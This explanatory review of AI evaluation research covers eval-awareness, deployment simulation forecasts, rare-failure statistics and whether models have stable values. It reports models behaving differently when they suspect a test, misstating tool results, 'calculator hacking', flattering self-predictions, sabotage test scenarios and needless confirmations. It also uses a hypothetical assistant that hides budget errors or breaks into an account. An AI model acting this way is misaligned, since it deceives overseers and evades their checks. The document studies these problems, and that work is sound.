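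By contrast, OpenAI's own comparison found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than when making comparable decisions in real use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), examined how agents respond when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task.

Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but the purpose they attributed to it did. Telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour fits this pattern, because it included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that there was one.

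*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model's reasoning sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated the request as a test of ability.

The assistant could make similar guesses about the building report. If it guesses that the report is a test of table formatting, it may skip the explanation, and the tester will underestimate how often it discloses in real use. The tester will overestimate that rate if the assistant guesses that it is being tested for honesty and discloses more readily than usual.

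Some of Nayan and colleagues' own results also complicate the idea of a best case. They gave harmful requests to 35 open models and added different statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. The models may have taken this statement as a sign of higher stakes, or as something only a tester would write.

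Researchers also can't infer much else about a model from how well it recognises tests. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of how well models recognise tests, how much framing changes their behaviour and how easily researchers can steer them. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant.

### Comparing tests with real work

Testers could avoid these problems if models were unable to tell a test from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to build such tests and compared them with logs of real work by UK AISI staff. The staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an AI model summarised the task in each log. The researchers then ran the same tasks in a simulation, where another AI model played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. Because the tasks were the same, a model could tell the simulation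 from real work only by other differences, such as an unrealistic user.

The researchers showed pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, to three Claude models and asked which transcript was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

That result is for ordinary coding tasks. The scenarios designed to test safety were easier to recognise as tests. In those, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. All three models rated these scenarios as more test-like than the real logs, and in their explanations they often described the situations as unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

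Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, GPT-5 and the three Claude models. This is encouraging, but the models could recognise the scenarios in which they behaved well as tests, and the scenarios they couldn't recognise as tests had no planned opportunity for sabotage. The results therefore don't show that the models refrained from sabotage when they believed the work was real. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not getting caught.

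An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem when the task itself causes it. An agent asked to help retrain its own successor might suspect a test even if the request is genuine, and it would then behave the same way in the test and in real use. This holds only if nothing else in the test reveals that it is a test, and if the test's tasks come up about as often in real use as they do in the test.

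*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that the task is often the main clue that a model is being tested. In its experiments with open models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was. The overlooked invoice gives a model little reason for suspicion because such errors turn up in ordinary work.

### When a model doesn't mention the test

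Testers often measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. Such a remark is good evidence that the model has considered that it might be in a test, but finding none is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which they mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests, although it was much better at recognising them.

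Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test may prompt a judgement it never made while working. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, the trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers, while its reasoning referred to a test question in only 17%.

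The sign is an imperfect label for tests because the model mostly adds it when a prompt looks like an exam. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added it to 5% of answers, and to 94% when the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. The model had evidently learned what the sign means, but it either failed to recognise most of these safety tests or recognised them without marking them.

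Another approach is to look for signs that a model recognises a test in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used activations to tell benchmark prompts from real chats in six open models. Given one random prompt of each kind, their method correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts contained no sign that the model recognised a test.

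Benchmark questions look different from chats, and the activations might reflect only that difference in format, so they don't prove that the models silently recognised the tests. Nayan and colleagues tested how much format matters by asking models to tell tests from real conversations when both kinds of transcript came in both formats. The accuracy of several models that had seemed to recognise tests fell to about chance.

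Researchers disagree about how well activations reveal hidden recognition. On the same scale, where 50% is guessing, Montoya and colleagues scored 81% for their main model and 71% for the smaller one after removing the mentions of testing. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods on their own model and found none reliable. The method with the best median score across four datasets reached about 72%, but it was close to chance on one of them. The studies used different models and behaviours, so both results could be correct, but a tester can't yet rely on activations to show which scenarios the model took for real work.

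### Replaying real conversations

If testers take their scenarios from real use, they don't have to guess what real use looks like. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method of this kind, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

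1. Take conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed.
2. Pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an AI grader check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
5. Use the share of replies with each fault as the forecast, then compare it with the real rate after release.

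UK AISI's replays of its July incident also restarted from a recorded run, but the investigators edited the record to find a cause. Deployment simulation leaves the record unchanged because the aim is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Testers also spread their runs across many different settings instead of repeating a few.

The company could apply the same method to its own records. It could take last year's reports, cut off each job just after the old assistant came across a mistake, and let the new assistant continue.

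Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved their software after the model's release but finalised the forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the real rates of misbehaviour.

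When a fault's rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a conventional test made up of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, did so in 54%.

These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the conventional test 7. Three of the conventional test's six misses were ties, because it had recorded no extremist content from any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the conventional test in 16. The simulation could also cover kinds of misbehaviour for which the conventional test had no prompts. Among all tracked faults that changed at least 1.5-fold, it predicted the direction of change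 correctly 84% of the time.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether a fault is rare or common. Even a forecaster who knew only which faults were common would get a high correlation, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others.

### Where the forecasts failed

A better comparison is with the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that the new model will have the same real rates as the earlier one. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that the simulation would be more accurate than this baseline. It was for 11 of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4, but not overall.

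The table shows five of the faults, as incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
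| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before release, developers most need to know about changes like the threefold rise in false statements about tools, which the previous-rate baseline missed entirely. The simulation beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the baseline for only 3 of the 9 faults whose rate changed less, because its own errors were larger than the changes.

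The overall score depends heavily on a few faults. It measures how surprising the real counts would be under each forecast, so a large miss on a common fault makes the score much worse. Without its miss on fabricated facts (fourth row), the simulation would have had the best score.

The largest forecasting error was for the fault in the last row, which the researchers call calculator hacking. The forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled. A developer who relied on it would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

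Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, so that the users' requests matched real use, the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Much of the problem may therefore be fixable, but the revised method has not yet been shown to work on new releases.

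Replayed conversations look much less like tests than conventional tests do. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The sample is less representative of the company's reports. It excludes business accounts and conversations with file attachments. The simulation also covers only the next reply, whereas the assistant must read accounts and emails over many steps. Testers can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

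In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had an AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then judged which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. So a model can imitate tthe tools' responses convincingly, at least for coding and when the judge is another AI model.

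Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, the replayed chats correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Forecasts of how often models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data.

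Even recent data can become outdated. For the typical fault, rates varied more over time within one release than from one release to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation. A forecast rate is also an average, so it can hide differences between settings.

### Bounds on rare failures

Some failures are rare enough that a test may not produce any. Suppose testers run 100 scenarios 50 times each and the assistant never hides an error. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually take as their upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

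(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 5,000 runs, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

But the runs may not be independent. Suppose the assistant always discloses the error in some scenarios and never does in others. All 50 runs of a scenario then give the same result, so the testers have only 100 independent trials. The bound becomes 3/100, or 3%, which is 50 times higher. In 100,000 real reports containing errors, a rate of 0.06% would mean 60 hidden errors, and a rate of 3% would mean 3,000.

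Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the assistant is safe in most scenarios but hides the error in 10% of runs in the bad ones. Fifty runs of a bad scenario would produce at least one failure 99.5% of the time, so if no run fails, at most about 3% of scenarios are bad and the overall failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

The testers can't tell from these results which bound is right, because when every run has the same outcome, there is no variation from which to estimate how closely runs within a scenario are related. Unless they have other evidence about how failures cluster, they should use 3%, which holds however the runs within a scenario are related. If they had run 5,000 different scenarios once each, they could have claimed 0.06% without that evidence.

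Larger samples give much lower bounds, but these bounds depend on further assumptions. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They infer that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, a fault would appear about 20 times in the sample, and very probably at least ten. The inference assumes that their search catches every fault that appears ten times or more. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is limited, since it comes from one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which the search would have caught in the earlier simulation.

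Even a simulation of 1 million conversations is too small to reliably catch rare catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, developers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations.

Testers can reduce that number by oversampling the situations where they expect trouble and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the manager has already announced the savings in 1% of real jobs, and the assistant hides its error in 4% of those and never in any others. A random sample of 1,000 jobs would contain 0.4 failures on average. If the testers instead draw half of the 1,000 jobs from those with announced savings, they can expect about 20 failures. Multiplying the 4% rate by the 1% share gives the overall rate of 0.04%. This works only if the testers guess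 correctly where the failures are.

### Settings that nobody sampled

The 0.06% and 3% bounds apply only to the kinds of setting from which the testers drew their scenarios. If the 100 scenarios include building projects, hospitals and charities but no payroll reports, the assistant could hide every payroll error and still pass. More runs or more building projects would not reveal this.

The bounds also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of those kinds of setting. Testers who write scenarios by hand choose what comes to mind and may leave out situations they find hard to imagine, so they need a separate argument that their scenarios resemble real ones.

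Replayed conversations do better on this point, since users bring up things that testers would never think of. But old conversations can't cover new abilities. If the company later lets the assistant pay invoices itself, its records won't include a case where the assistant discovers it has paid one twice. Williams and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing for such risks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing and monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests. Auditors can test a new ability before release, but they have to think of the right situation. Monitoring doesn't require that foresight, but it can detect a double payment only after the assistant has made it.

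## What a consistent pattern says about a model's values

A company can use a forecast of its assistant's behaviour without knowing what produces that behaviour. Safety researchers often also want to know what a model values, because this might help them predict what it will do in situations that no test or replayed conversation covers.

Even if an assistant makes the same choice in every test, it may not have the preference that the choice suggests, and if it does, it may not act on that preference in other ways. Suppose the assistant discloses its errors on building sites and in hospitals, in euros and in dollars, with and without an auditor. We might infer that it has a lasting preference for readers to have correct figures, and then predict that it will also act on that preference by, for example, pointing out a colleague's mistake or holding back a payment based on a wrong total.

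### Other explanations for the same choice

The assistant may behave consistently only because it has learned a phrase. If it ends every report by warning that earlier figures may have changed, a lenient grader could count that as disclosure every time. Refusal can also be a habit. An assistant that declines any task involving money will never write a report that hides a budget error. A tester can detect such habits by including tasks where there is no error to disclose, because the warning or the refusal will still appear.

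A consistent pattern may also come from a cue that all the cases share. If every scenario calls the invoice "overlooked", that word may prompt the disclosure. Similarly, harmful-sounding tool names seem to have kept o4-mini away from many of the harmful tools in *PropensityBench*. The tester has to notice the cue and remove it, which is hard if they think of it as part of the decision.

A simple decision rule can also produce consistent choices, as maximising expected value apparently did in the gambling experiments. In a plainer example, from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to rank a list of entities alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. This was to check that the models could follow ranking instructions and that their preferences weren't just alphabetical order. The result also shows that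 a model can order things very consistently without preferring any of them to the others.

The assistant might be following the rule "explain every total that has changed", and it would then pass every test with the invoice. To distinguish this rule from a preference for correct figures, a tester could write a report in which two errors cancel out. The total stays the same, so the rule gives the assistant no reason to mention the errors, even though two of the figures the manager relies on are wrong.

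Finally, the assistant may be playing a character. The operator's prompt might describe a scrupulous accountant, and developers train models to respond as a helpful assistant even without such a prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between many pairs of tasks. In each model, they found a pattern of activations that predicted how much it would favour new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

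In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, Gilg and colleagues could also control the choice by changing the pattern. The model picked a task about 1% of the time when they weakened the pattern for that task and strengthened it for the alternative, and about 99% of the time when they did the reverse. A learned phrase could hardly explain this. But when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher on the pattern than harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order. The researchers found no clear sign of a preference that stayed the same across characters. Tests of an assistant in its usual role are therefore weak evidence of what it would prefer in another role.

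### From a ranking to an action

Slama and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested whether a model's preferences affect what it does. Each model chose which it preferred from every pair of 72 entities, and the researchers used these choices to rank the entities for that model. In separate conversations, the models then did other things involving the same entities. The table shows how closely each behaviour followed the ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

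| What the model did | Correlation with its ranking |
|---|---|
| Ranked 36 of the entities directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advised a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided a $100,000 donation among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused more often to advise on less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered questions more accurately when a preferred entity would benefit | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |

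The two measures of preference agree closely, and all five models give advice that matches their preferences without being told to act on them. But "which should I donate to?" is a similar question to "which do you prefer?", and a model that had mostly read favourable text about an organisation might name it in answer to either. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals. The revised abstract from August 2026 describes simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences. If a model advised users according to its own ranking and against their wishes, that would be much stronger evidence that its preferences guide its actions.

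In practice, these refusals mean that users may get less help with some causes than with others and not know why. The reasons a model gives for refusing can also mislead. When the models answered reading questions on behalf of an entity, one of them was more likely to cite cheating as its reason for refusing if it ranked the entity low, although the task was the same for every entity.

BoolQ, a benchmark of reading questions, is a harder test of whether preferences affect performance. The researchers told each model that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On more complex agent tasks, the researchers found no effect of preferences, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

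Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested performance on tasks that leave more room for improvement. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three AI judges compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

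The judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a separate comparison, entries written after the models were told to try harder won 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their writing and the judges could detect the improvement. The outcomes in the prompt also affected what the models wrote. When winning would fund something harmful, their entry beat one written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time.

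These experiments are too narrow to support the conclusion in *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong post about them, that disturbing preferences found through paired choices are probably not a safety concern. They measured how well the models wrote, and developers train models to write well whoever benefits. A model can act on a preference without extra effort, for example by recommending one applicant over another or leaving a message out of a summary. The models also did weaker work for harmful causes, which is some evidence that the outcome can affect their work. The post mentions that they seemed to do worse work for some of the policies they ranked lowest, too.

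Other evidence suggests that preferences vary with the kind of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI model or a person, and judged the AI's advice to be closer to their own initial opinion. A model's advice in a real conversation may therefore follow the user's preferences more than its own.

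### What models say they would do

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than testing it, and we might expect a model that acted on settled values to answer accurately. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) with 11 models, many of which are now well behind the leading ones. The models answered questionnaires about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game, and then did the corresponding task. In some runs the task followed in the same conversation, and in others it began in a new one.

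The researchers varied the sampling settings, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire to produce 54 conditions for each model. They then checked, for example, whether a model behaved more cautiously in the conditions where it had reported more cautious intentions. The last column of the table compares only behaviour, showing how closely a model's behaviour across the conditions with the questionnaire in the conversation matched its behaviour without it.

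| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in its answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to another person's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

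In the second task, the model judged a moral dilemma, saw an opposing opinion and answered again. Its self-report predicted whether it would give in, but only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Testers who ask about a behaviour and then test it in the same conversation may therefore create the consistency they observe.

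On this task, the behaviour itself reversed in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.96 in the last column. The conditions in which these models gave in most with the questionnaire present were generally those in which they gave in least without it. The questionnaire's influence explains why answers to it stop predicting behaviour in a new conversation, but it is less clear why the behaviour reversed almost perfectly.

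Stereotyped associations were the most stable behaviour. A model's answers tended to be more stereotyped in conditions where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Its self-report was therefore informative, but a tester who took it at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different characters to play. This generally made the self-reports more stable across conversations, but it didn't make them match how the models behaved. A company that gives its assistant a conscientious character may therefore find that the assistant describes itself more consistently but doesn't work any more carefully.

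In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's predictions about itself contain anything specific to that model. They measured nine models on nine behavioural tests, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would show a behaviour more often:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
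|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. Its predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

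The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. When given only a description of the situation, the models gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, although its measured behaviour varied by subject. A model repeating a learned phrase would give this kind of answer, which is perfectly consistent but can't be used to predict when the behaviour will occur.

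The stronger result for honesty in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues doesn't contradict this. Their questionnaire covered one narrow behaviour and they compared conditions within one task, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared many situations. Neither study gives a company much reason to trust an assistant's statement that it would always correct a wrong figure, which most assistants would probably say.

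### Consistent conduct can be bad

Suppose an assistant never mentions its errors. It would be perfectly consistent across repeats, wordings and settings, and anyone who knew the pattern could predict its behaviour exactly. It would even pass the MASK honesty test, which doesn't penalise omissions.

Always refusing is safe only if doing nothing would cause no harm. Another assistant refuses to write any report that contains an error. It is just as consistent, and it never writes anything misleading. But the project manager still believes that spending is 4% under budget, just as they would if the assistant had stayed silent about the error.

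A third assistant discloses an error only when disclosure matters. It explains the overlooked invoice but doesn't mention a €3 discrepancy or a mistake the manager has already corrected. If four of a tester's ten cases are harmless like these, the assistant discloses the error in 60% of the ten, and its choice differs in 24 of the 45 possible pairs of cases. A tester who wrongly treated all ten as the same choice would rate this assistant the least consistent of the three, although it is the only one that follows the disclosure norm.

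Following that norm doesn't make the third assistant safe in other respects. If the manager ignored its message, it might break into the manager's account to correct the slides for the board, which would be a serious unsanctioned action even though the assistant was being honest about the budget.

### Predictable and erratic misconduct

Rabanser and colleagues take their preference for predictable failures from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. The same preference makes sense for an assistant's misconduct if operators know in which situations it will happen, can recognise them in advance and have another way to do the work. Without all three, the misconduct may be predictable in principle but no easier to manage.

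Erratic misconduct is sometimes easier to catch because it doesn't happen on every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Averaging several answers reduces only the variance. When researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

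Suppose one assistant hides its error at random in 20% of runs, and another hides it every time. A company runs each job three times and compares the reports. If the runs are independent, the chance that the first assistant hides the error in all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The second always hides it, so comparing its reports won't reveal the error. Comparing runs works as a safeguard for drafts, but not for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment.

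Consistent misconduct is also worse when a company uses many copies of the same assistant. If every copy hides overcharging by the same supplier, the company's losses all benefit that supplier and no report contradicts another. Copies that hide errors at random will eventually disagree about the same account, which gives someone a reason to investigate.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. They predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited because they measured bias and variance mainly on tasks with known correct answers, using models from 2025 or earlier. They also expect bias to dominate when developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the situation that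 worries many safety researchers most.

The damage a model does can matter more than how often or how predictably it misbehaves. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. A steady failure rate of 1% would not make such a system acceptable.

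### Does talk of "values" add anything?

Suppose the company's forecast of its assistant's behaviour has held up in new tests across tasks, wordings and incentives. A sceptic could argue that calling the pattern a value adds nothing to the forecast. The word also leads people to expect the model to act as a human would, for example by working harder for an outcome it values. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments show that this expectation can be very wrong for a model.

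Some philosophers would reply that having a value just means showing the right kind of pattern. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews several theories of desire. According to Robert Stalnaker, someone desires an outcome if they tend to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. On these views, the assistant could have values regardless of what is going on inside it.

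Representationalists, by contrast, hold that beliefs and desires depend on a system's internal states, so for them the pattern that Gilg and colleagues found in a model's activations is more relevant than any number of consistent answers. Other philosophers think desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, in which case behavioural tests could not settle whether a model has desires.

Stalnaker's definition links actions to beliefs, which suggests the right kind of pattern to look for. An assistant that wants the manager to have correct figures should act in whatever way it believes will achieve this. If the report template has no space for notes, it should send a message instead. If it mistakenly believes that the manager already knows about the invoice, it should stay silent. We wouldn't predict either behaviour from a habit of adding an explanatory paragraph to reports, or from a table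 of disclosure rates.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely it thinks various possibilities are and what it would decide. They then estimate how bad it must consider each kind of mistake for its decisions to make sense given those beliefs. If these estimates also predicted the model's decisions after its beliefs had changed, they would do more than summarise its past choices.

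The sceptic can still add every confirmed prediction to the forecast and drop the word "value". A company that uses the assistant for ten familiar kinds of report loses nothing by doing this, because the measured rates already cover its needs. But a developer who is about to let the assistant make payments has no measured rates for that task. A hypothesis about what the assistant is trying to achieve can at least help the developer decide what to test first, such as whether it would report making a payment twice.
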